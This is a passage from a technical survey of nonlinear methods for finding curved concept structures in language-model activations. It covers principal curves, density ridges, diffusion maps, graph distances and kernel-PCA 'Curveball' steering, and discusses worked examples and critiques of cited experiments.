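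Kégl and colleagues solved the existence problem by limiting the length. In their definition, a principal curve of length L minimizes

E[min_t ‖X − f(t)‖²]

over all curves no longer than L. They proved that such a curve exists for every distribution with finite variance. In exchange, they gave up some of the earlier requirements: the curve may have corners, it may cross itself, and several different curves may tie for the minimum.

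They estimate the curve with a chain of straight segments and show that, as the sample grows, the chain's average squared distance from the data approaches the best possible for that length. This result concerns how well the chain summarizes the data, not how close it lies to a curve that generated them. Finding the best chain exactly takes too much computation, so their practical algorithm starts with one segment along the first principal component and adds one vertex at a time. After each addition, it moves all the vertices to reduce the squared distance plus a penalty.

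The theory gives little guidance on choosing L, as Kégl and colleagues acknowledge. A curve that is too short cuts corners, and one that is too long chases noise. Delattre and Fischer (2018), in *On principal curves with a length constraint*, make both effects precise. They prove that the best curve always uses its full length, unless a curve of that length can pass through all the data. If the limit is longer than the circumference of the best circle, the curve must therefore spend the excess on detours towards individual points. They also show that a best curve has finite curvature and satisfies

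E[X − f(t̂) | t̂ = t] ν(dt) = −λ f″(dt),

where t̂ is the position to which a sample projects, ν is the distribution of these positions and λ is a positive number. The left side is the gap between the curve and the average of the data that project to it, which would be zero for a self-consistent curve. The second derivative f″ points towards the inside of a bend, so the data average lies outside the curve, and the gap is larger where the bend is sharper.

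On the noisy circle, this inward pull opposes the outward bias from noise. Among circles, a length limit of exactly 2πρ selects the correct one, but setting that limit requires already knowing the radius ρ.

Delattre and Fischer also show that a positive fraction of the data projects exactly to each end of an open curve, so all the samples at a given end receive the same position. A curve fitted to ages in this way could not rank the samples beyond each end, which matters if the extreme ages are of interest. They also prove that a best curve in the plane never crosses itself, but the proof does not cover the higher dimensions of neural activations.

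### Recovery as the noise vanishes

In *Estimation via length-constrained generalized empirical principal curves under small noise*, Delattre and Fischer (2019) prove that a length-limited curve can recover the curve that generated the data if the noise shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Their model is y = g(t) + ε, with both the length of g and the size of the noise unknown. They fit a curve at each of many lengths, then choose the length that minimizes the average distance to the samples plus a penalty on curves with stretches that few samples project onto. The Hausdorff distance between the chosen curve and the true one then tends to zero.

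The theorem's assumptions are unusually mild. The noise can be unbounded, the true curve may cross itself, and its reach may be zero. However, the theorem gives no convergence rate, so researchers cannot use it to work out how many samples are enough. It also does not guarantee that the chosen length is right, only that it is not too short. Delattre and Fischer explain that the length is hard to determine because a long curve with little noise and a shorter one with more noise can produce the same cloud.

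Two of the conditions fail for weekdays. One requires a minimum density of samples along the whole curve, but Engels and colleagues found the ordinary day names clustered at seven corners. The other requires the scatter to shrink as the sample grows, but the scatter in activations comes mostly from the rest of the text, so collecting more excerpts of the same kind does not reduce it.

### Ridges of the density

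A density ridge does not require a limit on length. Picture the density of the data as the height of a landscape. On a ridge, the ground falls away to both sides, but it may rise or fall along the crest. To make this exact, take the gradient ∇p(x) of the density p and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Sort the Hessian's eigenvalues from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D, and let V be the matrix whose columns are all the eigenvectors except the first. Chen, Genovese and Wasserman (2015), in *Asymptotic Theory for Density Ridges*, define the ridge as the set of points where

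V Vᵀ ∇p(x) = 0 and λ₂(x) < 0.

The first condition means the density has no slope in any direction across the ridge, and the second means it curves downwards in all of those directions. Leaving out the first two eigenvectors instead of one gives a ridge that is a surface.

The true density is unknown, so one estimates it by placing a small bump of width h, the bandwidth, on each of the n samples:

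p̂(x) = (1/(n hᴰ)) Σᵢ K(‖x − Xᵢ‖/h).

To find the ridge of this estimate, most people use an algorithm that Ozertem and Erdogmus published in 2011, subspace-constrained mean shift. Ordinary mean shift takes a point x, averages the samples with weights that decline with distance from x, and moves the point to that average. If the bumps are Gaussian, this step always points uphill, so repeating it leads to a peak. The constrained version removes the part of the step that runs along the ridge:

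x ← x + V Vᵀ m(x),

where m(x) is the mean-shift step and V now comes from the Hessian of log p̂. The point therefore climbs to the crest and stops there. Points released from many places trace out the whole ridge. The output is a set of points with no order, so someone who wants to steer along it must first link them into a curve.

*Stable Density Ridges* (Qiao, 2026) shows that these points do not in general settle on the ridge defined above, contrary to what statisticians had believed for years. The directions in V rotate as a point moves, and the definition ignores this rotation. The points settle instead on what Qiao calls the stable ridge, which keeps the condition V Vᵀ ∇p(x) = 0 but replaces λ₂ with the corresponding eigenvalue of the Jacobian of V Vᵀ ∇p, whose real part must be negative. The two ridges can thus differ only in which stretches of the same zero set they include. On a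 symmetric noisy circle they coincide, because each point moves straight in or out and the directions do not rotate. Qiao also found that the original algorithm takes smaller steps as the bandwidth shrinks, which makes it slow on large samples, and that a constant step size fixes this.

If the noise stays the same, the ridge for the circle lies slightly inside the true curve. Gaussian noise from the ring spreads over less area inside than outside, so the density peaks slightly inside the ring. The ridge has a radius of about ρ − σ²/(2ρ), which is too small by the same amount that the principal curve's radius is too large.

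Gupta and colleagues' weekday measurements suggest how large these errors could be. In web text, the measurements scatter by 0.65 ring radii, which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.46 along each axis of the plane if the noise is equal along both. Removing the shift that all seven days share reduces σ to about 0.16. The table shows the radius each fit would approach with unlimited data if the true radius were 1 and the noise were Gaussian.

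| Fit | Approximate formula | σ = 0.16 | σ = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled averages | ρ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Principal curve | ρ + σ²/(2ρ) | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Density ridge | ρ − σ²/(2ρ) | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Errors of this size are tolerable in the first column and substantial in the second. But an unlabelled method cannot remove the shared shift, because that requires the list of day names.

The bandwidth h adds to the ridge's error, because smoothing with a Gaussian kernel has the same effect as raising the noise variance from σ² to σ² + h². Once this total exceeds half the squared radius, the ring-shaped ridge disappears and the density has a single peak at the centre. If σ is 0.46 radii, this happens at a bandwidth of 0.54 radii. Chen and colleagues therefore give guarantees for the ridge of the smoothed density, without addressing its distance from the ridge of the true density. They point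 out that the smoothed ridge is always well defined if the kernel is smooth, whereas the true one may have sharp corners or not exist.

### What newer definitions guarantee

Recent work has strengthened the theory of principal curves, mostly for particular kinds of curve. Warren and colleagues minimize the average squared distance from the data to the curve plus β times the curve's length. They show that a minimizer exists and changes only slightly when the data distribution does. They also prove that a practical algorithm approaches the correct solution to this problem as the sample and the number of points along the curve grow. The algorithm alternates between assigning samples to those points and moving the points. Statisticians had used similar algorithms for decades on heuristic grounds. The length penalty shrinks a circle's radius by πβ, so recovering the true curve requires β to fall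 towards zero.

Their definition requires only a distance between data points, so each data point can be a distribution. In their application, each data point is the collection of cells from one embryo of unknown age, and the distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far mass must move to turn one distribution into another. If the true path does not cross itself and the measurement noise vanishes, the fit recovers the order of the embryos but not which end comes first. On a real series of mouse embryos, it ordered the samples about as well as established methods did. A similar problem arises with language models when a researcher can group prompts by their value of some concept but does not know the order of the groups.

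*Monotone Curve Estimation via Convex Duality* (Lim, Nam and Sohn, 2025) studies curves along which all coordinates increase together. It proves that a best-fitting curve of this kind exists and bounds its error on unseen data. In two dimensions, the method looks for convex functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) − x₁x₂ is zero on a monotone curve and positive everywhere else. The average of this expression over the data then measures how badly the curve fits. The method suits supply curves and metal prices, but it cannot fit a ring, because each coordinate of a ring rises and then falls.

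Hallin, Nordhausen and Radojicic (2026), in *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components*, map the data to a uniform distribution on a ball using optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Their principal curves are the paths in the data that correspond to the ball's radii. The method is consistent and does not require finite variance. But on a symmetric ring these paths are straight lines out from the centre, so they cross the ring instead of following it. They also note that consistency results for principal surfaces remain limited, which matters for concepts with two coordinates, such as colour.

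### What stands in the way for language models

No one appears to have published a principal curve or density ridge fitted to a language model's activations. Wurgaft and colleagues read the order of the weekdays from the activations, but they first average over labelled answers. The manifold method in *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts with several values, is the same labelled spline.

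The most closely related work is *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), which models the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, without labels, as a large collection of Gaussian regions, each with a centre and a few directions in which activations vary around it. In steering tests, this method often did better than sparse autoencoders. Flat patches like these can cover a curved shape, but the method does not specify how one patch joins the next, so it does not by itself provide a path. *MAxBench* tests the method by picking the region most associated with the target concept, which requires labels.

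The main obstacle is that the noise consists of other concepts. Near the centre of a cluster, a ridge follows the direction in which the data spread most widely, and Hastie and Stuetzle's algorithm starts from the direction of greatest variance overall. On the prompts in which the hour varied more than the weekday, either method would probably trace the time of day, at least partly. It would help to isolate a promising subspace first, as Engels and colleagues did with groups of sparse-autoencoder directions. One could then fit a principal curve inside such a group, although the curve's quality would also depend on the grouping.

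Scatter also hides gaps. Suppose the model represented the seven days as seven separate points on a circle. With the scatter found in web text, Gaussian noise would blur them until the density along the ring varied by less than 2%. With the smaller scatter, the density would be about twenty times higher at a day than between two days. An unlabelled fit to the raw activations would return a smooth ring in either case. Even with clear gaps, a ridge can run from one cluster to the next, because a ridge is defined by how density changes across it, with no minimum density required along it.

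The error of a density estimate also grows steeply with the dimension D. The uses of ridges that Qiao lists, such as tracing filaments of galaxies, blood vessels and earthquake faults, involve data in only two or three dimensions.

There is little reason to prefer principal curves or density ridges for weekdays or ages, because labels are easy to get and remove the bias that comes from guessing each sample's position. These methods would be more useful for concepts without such labels, such as sycophancy. But the researcher would still have to collect some kind of judgements to learn which concept the curve follows and which end is which.

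## Following the data with diffusion maps and graph distances

A principal curve needs a starting shape, and a density ridge needs an estimate of the density in every dimension of the space. Graph methods make a weaker assumption, that samples very close together are neighbours on the manifold and that longer distances are unreliable. Linking each sample to its nearest neighbours should then trace out the shape, whether it is a line, a loop or a surface, without labels or a given order.

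Labels can then be added after the search. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) looks for concepts in language models with UMAP, which lays out a neighbour graph in a few dimensions, and HDBSCAN, which finds clusters in the result. Once the clusters are found, another language model names each one from its most frequent tokens and some sample contexts.

### A random walk over the samples

Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Diffusion maps*, turn the links into a random walk. Every pair of samples gets a Gaussian weight,

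kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/ε),

where √ε is the bandwidth, roughly the distance at which two samples stop counting as neighbours. The next step corrects for uneven sampling. The sum qᵢ = Σⱼ kᵢⱼ is large where samples crowd together, and dividing by it weakens the links there:

k̃ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ / (qᵢqⱼ)^α.

Finally, dividing each row by its total gives Pᵢⱼ = k̃ᵢⱼ / Σₘ k̃ᵢₘ, the probability that a walker at sample i steps to sample j.

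The matrix power Pᵗ describes t steps of the random walk, so t controls the scale of the analysis. Coifman and Lafon illustrate this with 900 points in three clusters. After 8 steps the walker has rarely left its starting cluster, after 64 the two nearest clusters have merged, and after 1,024 the walker's position no longer depends on where it started.

The diffusion distance between two samples compares where walkers starting from each would end up:

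Dₜ(x, y)² = Σᵤ (pₜ(x, u) − pₜ(y, u))² / π(u).

Here pₜ(x, u) is the probability of getting from x to u in t steps, and π(u) is the share of time a walker spends at u in the long run. The distance is small when many short routes join x and y. It also equals

Σₗ λₗ²ᵗ (ψₗ(x) − ψₗ(y))²,

where ψₗ and λₗ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of P. If each sample gets the coordinates λ₁ᵗψ₁(x), λ₂ᵗψ₂(x) and so on, the straight-line distance between two samples in these coordinates is therefore their diffusion distance. These coordinates are the diffusion map. They leave out the first eigenvector, which is constant, and a few of them usually suffice because the smaller eigenvalues vanish quickly as t grows.

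The exponent α decides how much the sampling density affects the result. Coifman and Lafon placed points unevenly along closed curves in three dimensions and gave them to the algorithm unordered. With α = 1, the first two coordinates formed a perfect circle, with the points spaced as they had been along the curve. With α = 0, the circle developed corners where points were dense. For weekdays, α = 1 seems the better choice because it shows any bunching without distorting the ring. The eigenvalues also help distinguish clusters from a ring. Seven well-separated clusters would give six eigenvalues close to one followed by a drop, whereas an evenly filled ring gives a steady decline.

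### Seven days around a circle

In an example with ε = 1, the seven days of the week lie at the corners of a regular heptagon of radius 1, with one sample per day. Days m steps apart have a squared distance of 2 − 2cos(2πm/7), which gives weights of 1, 0.47, 0.09 and 0.02 for m = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The sampling density is the same at every day, so α makes no difference. Dividing the weights by their row total of 2.16 gives the transition probabilities. A walker on Monday stays there with probability 0.46, moves to Tuesday or Sunday with probability 0.22 each, to Wednesday or Saturday with 0.04 each, and to Thursday or Friday with 0.01 each.

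Now number the days from 0 to 6, give day j the value cos(2πj/7), and ask what value the walker finds on average after one step. Moving m days forwards is as likely as moving m days back, and

½[cos(2π(j + m)/7) + cos(2π(j − m)/7)] = cos(2πm/7) · cos(2πj/7).

One step therefore multiplies every day's value by the same number,

λ₁ = 0.46 + 2(0.22 × 0.62 − 0.04 × 0.22 − 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.70.

So the cosine is an eigenvector of P, and by the same argument, so is the sine. Plotting each day at (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)) puts it at an angle that gives its place in the week. The next pair of eigenvectors, which completes two cycles over the week, has an eigenvalue of 0.31. After four steps, the first pair has a weight of 0.24 and the second has a weight of 0.009, so the map is close to a circle.

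Shuffling the samples would not change the angles, so the calendar order comes from the positions alone. The method cannot determine where the week starts or which way it runs, because any rotation or reflection of the first pair is an equally good solution.

The diffusion map loses the order of the points when the bandwidth ε is very large or very small. If ε is very large, the walker is equally likely to jump to any point, and every eigenvalue except the first falls to zero. If ε is very small, the walker never moves, and every eigenvalue is one.

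For samples spread evenly along an open curve, with s running from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the first two eigenvectors are approximately cos(πs) and cos(2πs). Because cos(2πs) = 2cos²(πs) − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola with two ends rather than a closed curve. We can therefore use the data to tell a line from a loop, a choice that Wurgaft and colleagues had to make themselves.

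The same repetition can push a surface's second dimension into a later coordinate. On a flat strip 5.5 times as long as it is wide, the first five coordinates all describe the length, and the sixth is the first to describe the width. In *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024) suspect that this problem explains why Laplacian eigenmaps, a close relative of the diffusion map, fails to keep both dimensions of a noisy rolled-up sheet.

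Diffusion maps do not remove variation from other concepts either. Suppose the hour and the weekday each trace a ring, vary independently and move the activation in perpendicular directions. The Gaussian weight is then the product of an hour factor and a weekday factor, and a pair of eigenvectors encodes the weekday angle. The larger ring has the larger eigenvalue, so if the hour varies more, its pair comes first, as in PCA, and the analyst still has to identify the weekday pair.

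### Shortest paths and wrong links

Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) introduced in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, uses the same neighbours but measures the distance between two samples as the length of the shortest path through a graph. The graph links each sample to its k nearest neighbours, or to all samples within a fixed radius, and each link's length is the straight-line distance between the samples it joins. Isomap then computes low-dimensional coordinates whose straight-line distances approximate the path lengths. To do so, it puts the squared path lengths in a matrix S, computes K = −½HSH, where H subtracts the row and column averages, and takes the leading eigenvectors of K, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

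Graph distances follow the shortest route through the links between points, so one wrong link can distort many of them. On a horseshoe-shaped curve 100 units long whose ends are 2 units apart, a single link between the ends reduces the distance between them from 100 to 2. It also shortens the route between every pair of points more than 51 units apart along the curve, which is 24% of all pairs if the samples are evenly spread. Isomap would then show the horseshoe as a ring, and a researcher who fitted ages this way might conclude that the model represents age as a cycle.

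Coifman and Lafon describe diffusion distance as very robust to noise, "unlike the geodesic distance", because it sums over all routes between two points instead of using only one. *A survey of unsupervised learning methods for high-dimensional uncertainty quantification* (Kontolati, Loukrezis and colleagues, 2022) repeats this reasoning. It holds when every neighbourhood contains many samples, because a random walker then rarely crosses any one stray link. It fails for a sparse curve where each sample is linked only to the one before it and the one after, because a stray link between the two ends turns the line into a loop and distorts both distances.

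Researchers have long tried to remove such links. Gashler and Martinez (2012) designed an algorithm, CycleCut, that under common conditions is guaranteed to remove all of them without breaking the graph apart. Saidi and colleagues instead use a measure called Ollivier–Ricci curvature. For a link between x and y it is

κ(x, y) = 1 − W(μₓ, μᵧ) / d(x, y),

where W is the average distance one must travel to move the neighbours of x onto the neighbours of y. Within a well-connected group the two samples share many neighbours, so W is small and κ is positive. A link that crosses a gap joins two groups with no other connection, so W is large and κ is strongly negative.

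On five synthetic surfaces, a curvature threshold alone removed nearly all the wrong links but also 13–18% of the good ones. Saidi and colleagues therefore remove the suspect links provisionally, measure the distance between each link's ends through the remaining graph, and restore the link if that distance is short. This method removed none of the good links and at least 89% of the wrong ones on every surface. Isomap could unroll the noisy sheet only after they had pruned its graph this way.

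### From coordinates back to activations

A diffusion map only assigns coordinates to the samples it was given. Steering also requires a way to convert new activations to coordinates and points on the map back to activations.

Placing a new activation is straightforward. The eigenvector equation itself gives a formula,

ψₗ(x) = (1/λₗ) Σⱼ p(x, xⱼ) ψₗ(xⱼ),

so the new activation takes a weighted average of its neighbours' coordinates. The return journey is harder because the map discards information. The seven-day calculation used only the fact that the weights depend on how many days apart two samples are. The rippled ring that Karkada and colleagues derived also has this property, so it would produce the same flat circle, and the circle contains no trace of the ripples.

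One remedy is to average the samples whose coordinates lie near the target. On a ring, this is much like a labelled fit that uses the map's estimates as labels, and averaging over an arc pulls the result inwards, as it does for principal curves. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) instead trains neural networks to map activations to coordinates and back, with a diffusion-based distance as the target. Paths from this version steered weekdays and months no better than a straight line did. The paper's other variants trained on 64 principal components failed in the same way, so the diffusion distance may not be the cause.

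Graph distances offer a way around the problem, because the shortest route between two samples runs through other samples, and these are already activations.

### A neighbour graph of 2,000 personas

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, apply this idea to the personas that a language model can adopt. Personas have no natural order, and nobody can list the coordinates along which they vary. The team took about 1,500 short descriptions from PersonaHub, a synthetic collection covering professions, demographics and values, and 500 literary characters from CoSER. They gave each description or character to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B as an instruction, then asked each persona 40 questions adapted from personality inventories.

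For each answer, they recorded the activation at the last token and subtracted the activation for the same question without a persona. The average of these 40 differences represents the persona. This averaging removes much of the variation between questions, so the points used for fitting are less noisy than raw activations. PCA then reduces the 4,096 dimensions to between 200 and 500, enough to keep 99% of the variance.

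Two estimators give an intrinsic dimension between 15 and 23, depending on the model and layer, whereas a weekday ring has one dimension. A grid with only two positions per dimension would have over a million points in 20 dimensions, and the graph has 2,000 points. Diffusion maps would have the same problem. Coifman and Lafon's error estimate implies that halving the bandwidth at the same accuracy requires 8 times as many samples on a curve, but about four million times as many on a 20-dimensional manifold.

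Xu and colleagues link each persona to its k nearest neighbours, with k set to five times the intrinsic dimension, or about 115 for Llama. They weight the links by local variation. Around each persona they find the main directions vₐ in which its neighbours differ from it and the variance λₐ along each, and measure a displacement u as

‖u‖² = Σₐ (vₐ · u)² / (λₐ + ε),

where ε is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. A step in a direction in which personas commonly differ is therefore cheap, and a step in a rare direction is expensive. The length of a link is the average of the values computed at its two ends, and the distance between two personas is the shortest route through the graph.

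To find out whether this distance is meaningful, they tested it against the personas' behaviour. The models answered 150 situational questions in character, 48 of them multiple-choice, and the similarity of two personas' answers defined how alike they are. Each test item consists of an anchor persona, one from the 5% that behave most like it, and one from the 20% that behave least like it. A distance scores a point if it places the similar persona nearer to the anchor, so guessing scores 50%. The results for Llama were as follows.

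| Distance between activations | All questions | Multiple-choice only |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (straight line) | 62.1% | 60.2% |
| Mahalanobis (one weighting of directions for all personas) | 64.3% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion map | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| Isomap | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Xu and colleagues' graph distance | 68.2% | 65.2% |

The top and bottom entries are in the same order in all three models. The multiple-choice column is a useful check because it does not use another neural network to determine which answers are similar. Even the best distance gets nearly a third of the items wrong, although the unlike persona is always at least three times as far from the anchor in behaviour as the like one, and human judges agreed with the intended answer on 86% of a sample of 200 items.

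Xu and colleagues attribute 2.2 points of the gain to weighting directions, 1.5 to following the graph, and the last 2.4 to doing both. Another of their results makes this breakdown doubtful. When they replaced the weighted links in their method with Euclidean ones, the score fell to 63.8%. Isomap, which also follows shortest routes over Euclidean links, scored 65.8%. Since two such similar procedures differ by two points, the 1.5-point gain from following the graph is weak evidence that curvature matters.

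They also find that the gain over Euclidean distance grows with the ratio of graph distance to straight-line distance, from 1.4 points in the lowest quarter of Llama pairs to 11.7 in the highest. Part of this trend is unavoidable, because neither distance can do much better than the other where the two agree. But the trend is still informative, because the graph distance is usually the better guide where they disagree.

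### What the smooth curve adds to the steering

For steering, Xu and colleagues take the shortest route between two personas, smooth it with a cubic spline and choose ten evenly spaced points along it. They convert each point back to 4,096 dimensions by reversing the PCA, rescale the resulting vector and add it to the model's activation. The rescaling makes the vector's length change steadily from one persona's to the other's, so the curve determines only the vector's direction.

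One of their worked examples goes from a paediatrician who avoids conflict to a combative trial lawyer, both asked how they would respond to criticism in a meeting. Halfway along the straight line, the model's answer is a self-contradictory plan to "both appreciate and challenge the criticism". Halfway along the curve, its answer acknowledges the valid points and proposes a follow-up meeting to present evidence.

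The straight line is a weak baseline, as it was for Wurgaft and colleagues, but this comparison also includes a better one, the same route through the graph without the spline. The table compares the straight line, the unsmoothed route and the smoothed route on the 50 pairs of personas with a high ratio of graph distance to straight-line distance. Each cell gives the results in that order.

| Model | Coherence of answers | Steady change of traits | Closeness to real personas | PersonaGym score (1–5) |
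|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.58 / 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.41 / 0.57 / 0.62 | 3.12 / 3.40 / 3.71 |
| Qwen | 0.55 / 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.38 / 0.54 / 0.58 | 2.98 / 3.28 / 3.58 |
| Mistral | 0.53 / 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.47 / 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.36 / 0.56 / 0.55 | 2.85 / 3.18 / 3.42 |

Coherence is the average similarity between the model's answers at one point on the path. Passing near real personas accounts for 0.09 of the 0.14 gain in coherence on Llama and all of the gain on Mistral. The spline contributes more to steady change, the share of steps on which a personality score moves towards its target. It accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.16 or 0.17 gained in each model. The spline also accounts for about half the gain on PersonaGym, an outside benchmark for role-playing. Closeness to real personas is weaker evidence, since it is measured with the same graph distance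 that produced the route.

The smooth curve therefore does help, mainly by making the transition more even, but it is less clear whether its curvature is responsible. With about 115 neighbours per persona, a route between two personas probably has only a few stops, and Xu and colleagues do not explain how they place ten points on an unsmoothed route. If they place each point at the nearest stop, some consecutive points will be identical, and each repeat will count as a failure to change steadily. Spacing the ten points evenly along straight segments between the stops would remove this disadvantage and show what the curvature contributes. The scores also lack standard errors, so the smaller gaps of 0.04 or 0.05 are hard to judge.

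Steering with a diffusion map scored better on coherence than the straight line but worse than the unsmoothed route, with 0.63 on Llama. That score also depends on how Xu and colleagues mapped diffusion coordinates back to activations, which they do not describe.

On high-ratio pairs, human raters gave the smooth curve 3.91 out of 5 for naturalness and the straight line 3.18. On low-ratio pairs, they rated the two almost equally, with 3.72 for the curve and 3.65 for the line. The raters did not see the unsmoothed route.

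### Uneven sampling and the meaning of curvature

Xu and colleagues claim that their personas lie on a manifold whose curvature varies. The Ollivier–Ricci curvature, averaged over each persona's links, is mostly positive for professionals such as teachers and engineers, and negative for fictional characters. Since the professionals are crowded together and the fictional characters are not, this pattern could come from uneven sampling.

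Their control sorts the personas into five groups by local density and compares the types within each group. The types still differ in curvature in every group (p < 0.001). They also report a rank correlation of 0.08 between density and curvature on Llama, and mistakenly call it non-significant. With 2,000 personas, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.022, so 0.08 is more than 3.5 standard deviations from zero. The correlations for Qwen (0.11) and Mistral (0.06) are also significant, even after correction for testing three models. The error barely weakens the argument, though, because density explains only about 1% of the variation in curvature ranks, or less.

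A more serious problem is that the types differ in more than density. The fictional characters and the professionals come from different datasets, and differences in how the descriptions were written could separate them into clusters. Ollivier–Ricci curvature is sensitive to clusters, which is why Saidi and colleagues can use it to find the links between them. A tight group of teachers and a loosely connected group of villains could therefore produce the reported pattern even in a flat space, and matching the types on density would not remove it.

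Varying curvature also would not show that straight lines are bad for steering. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral has zero curvature in this sense, because rolling does not stretch it, but a straight line between two of its layers leaves the paper. Xu and colleagues ran their method on such a sheet with 5,000 points, and when there was little noise, their estimated distances correlated at 0.94 with the true ones. They did not report the curvature the method found there, though a value near zero would have made the persona result more convincing.

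The control also leaves out the distances, which by construction depend on how the personas are sampled. Dividing by the local variance makes a step of a given length count as shorter where personas are spread out. All else being equal, the shortest routes therefore tend to pass through sparse regions, although Xu and colleagues intend them to stay in populated ones. Adding more teachers to the pool would lengthen routes through the region around teachers and could change which route is shortest, even though the model hadn't changed. Coifman and Lafon's α = 1 correction is meant to remove this kind of dependence, but the persona graph has no equivalent.

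## One smooth map for the whole space, by kernel PCA or a trained encoder

Diffusion maps and graph distances both start by deciding which samples are neighbours. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that neighbourhoods are very hard to define in high dimensions without an enormous amount of data, so they fit one smooth map to all the samples. The map must be able to place new activations, because steering acts on prompts that were not in the fit. It must also describe the data well with a few coordinates that can be meaningfully averaged and subtracted, and it must provide an approximate way back to activations. UMAP fails the first requirement because placing a new point means rerunning its optimisation, which would change the layout.

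Raval and colleagues chose kernel PCA with a low-degree polynomial partly because it has few settings, which they expect to help it generalise. But an activation in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, and a quadratic polynomial in that many variables has about 2.1 million coefficients. They fitted the map to at most 2,000 activations, so having few settings does not by itself ensure that the map will generalise to new prompts.

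### Kernel PCA on an arc

Kernel PCA replaces each activation x with a longer list of numbers φ(x), its features, and then does ordinary PCA on the features. If an activation had only two numbers, the features for a polynomial of degree 2 could be

φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, 1).

The inner product of two such lists simplifies to k(x, y) = (x·y + 1)², which is the kernel. PCA needs only inner products, so nobody has to write out the features. The kernel values for all pairs of samples form a matrix K. PCA also needs features with an average of zero, and subtracting the average feature list from every sample turns K into

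K̃ = HKH,

where H subtracts row and column averages, as in Isomap. Each principal direction v must be a weighted sum of the samples' centred features, v = Σᵢ aᵢφ̃(xᵢ), because the data do not vary in any other direction. Substituting this sum into PCA's eigenvector equation gives

K̃a = λa.

When the weights aᵢ are scaled so that λ‖a‖² = 1, the coordinate of any activation x along v is Σᵢ aᵢ k̃(x, xᵢ), where k̃ is the centred kernel.

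On a circle of radius 1, two points separated by an angle Δ have the kernel value

(1 + cos Δ)² = 3/2 + 2 cos Δ + ½ cos 2Δ.

Evenly spread samples therefore get the coordinates √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, (cos 2θ)/√2 and (sin 2θ)/√2. The kernel keeps the ring curved and adds ripples of half its amplitude, much like those that Karkada and colleagues derived from the statistics of text. The equation of a circle does become linear, because x₁² + x₂² is the sum of two features. A flat cut in feature space can therefore separate an inner circle from an outer one, which no straight line in the plane can do.

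### The way back to activations

Steering halfway along the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) shows why it is difficult to get from a feature list back to an activation. The midpoint between the two endpoints' feature lists is (½, ½, 0, √2/2, √2/2, 1). Only the activation (½, ½) matches the fourth and fifth entries, but it has x₁² = ¼ instead of ½, and x₁x₂ = ¼ instead of 0. The midpoint therefore has no exact pre-image.

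*Kernel Principal Component Analysis and its Applications in Face Recognition* (2012) defines a common substitute, the activation whose features lie closest to the target. In this example, that activation is (½, ½), the middle of the straight chord. Elsewhere along the path, the closest activation lies slightly inside the chord. Taking a straight step in kernel space and then mapping back this way therefore does not follow the arc.

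Another inverse takes a weighted average of the training samples whose kernel coordinates are near the target, a method that also works with diffusion maps. If the samples lie on an arc, the result also lies near the arc, but the curvature comes from the samples. Averaging the samples nearest to the chord's midpoint, without kernel PCA, would give nearly the same point.

Another inverse, kernel ridge regression, learns a function from kernel coordinates back to activations. The Python library scikit-learn uses this method, by default with the same kernel in both directions. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, tested it on two nested circles with a Gaussian kernel, and it moved points from one circle onto the other. They propose a simpler inverse,

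x̂ = x̄ + Wz,

where x̄ is the average activation, z holds the kernel coordinates and W is the matrix that best reconstructs the samples. They fitted both inverses to 2,000 images of handwritten digits, with a polynomial kernel and 50 components. On 1,000 other images, kernel ridge regression had a mean squared error of 0.0031 and the simpler inverse 0.0055. After they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, both had an error of 0.017. The curved inverse was thus better only when there was little noise.

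### Curveball steering

Raval and colleagues start with two contrasting sets of activations, such as those for answers that seek power and answers that do not. They average each set in kernel coordinates and take the unit vector u from one average to the other. To steer a new activation x by a strength s, they compute

x′ = g(z(x) + su) + [x − g(z(x))],

where z(x) gives the kernel coordinates and g is the approximate inverse. The term in brackets is the residual, the part of x that a trip to kernel space and back loses. Twenty coordinates cannot hold everything in an activation, so without the residual, steering would also erase much of what the activation represents about the rest of the text.

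Whether this differs from linear steering depends on g. With the inverse from N'konzi and Klus, the result simplifies to x′ = x + sWu, which adds the same vector to every activation. If the analyst keeps all the components, that vector points exactly along the difference between the two class averages. With scikit-learn's inverse and a quadratic kernel, the path is a parabola whose initial direction depends on the starting point. Raval and colleagues found that the steering shifts varied in length and direction between activations, so their inverse was nonlinear. They describe kernel ridge regression as their inverse for language-model activations, but also say that weighted averaging was more stable for steering.

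They tested Curveball on Llama 3.2 1B and on Phi 3.5 mini, a small model from Microsoft. A language model generated between 2,067 and 4,889 examples for each of eight concepts. For multiple-choice questions, the table gives the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For open-ended answers, it gives the increase in a 0-to-100 score from another language model. Each cell lists linear steering first, then Curveball.

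| Concept | Type of question | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Multiple-choice | 14 / 24 | 0.6 / 25.4 |
| Wealth-seeking | Multiple-choice | 15 / 28 | 2.3 / 6.7 |
| Power-seeking | Multiple-choice | 16 / 47 | 2.9 / 14.9 |
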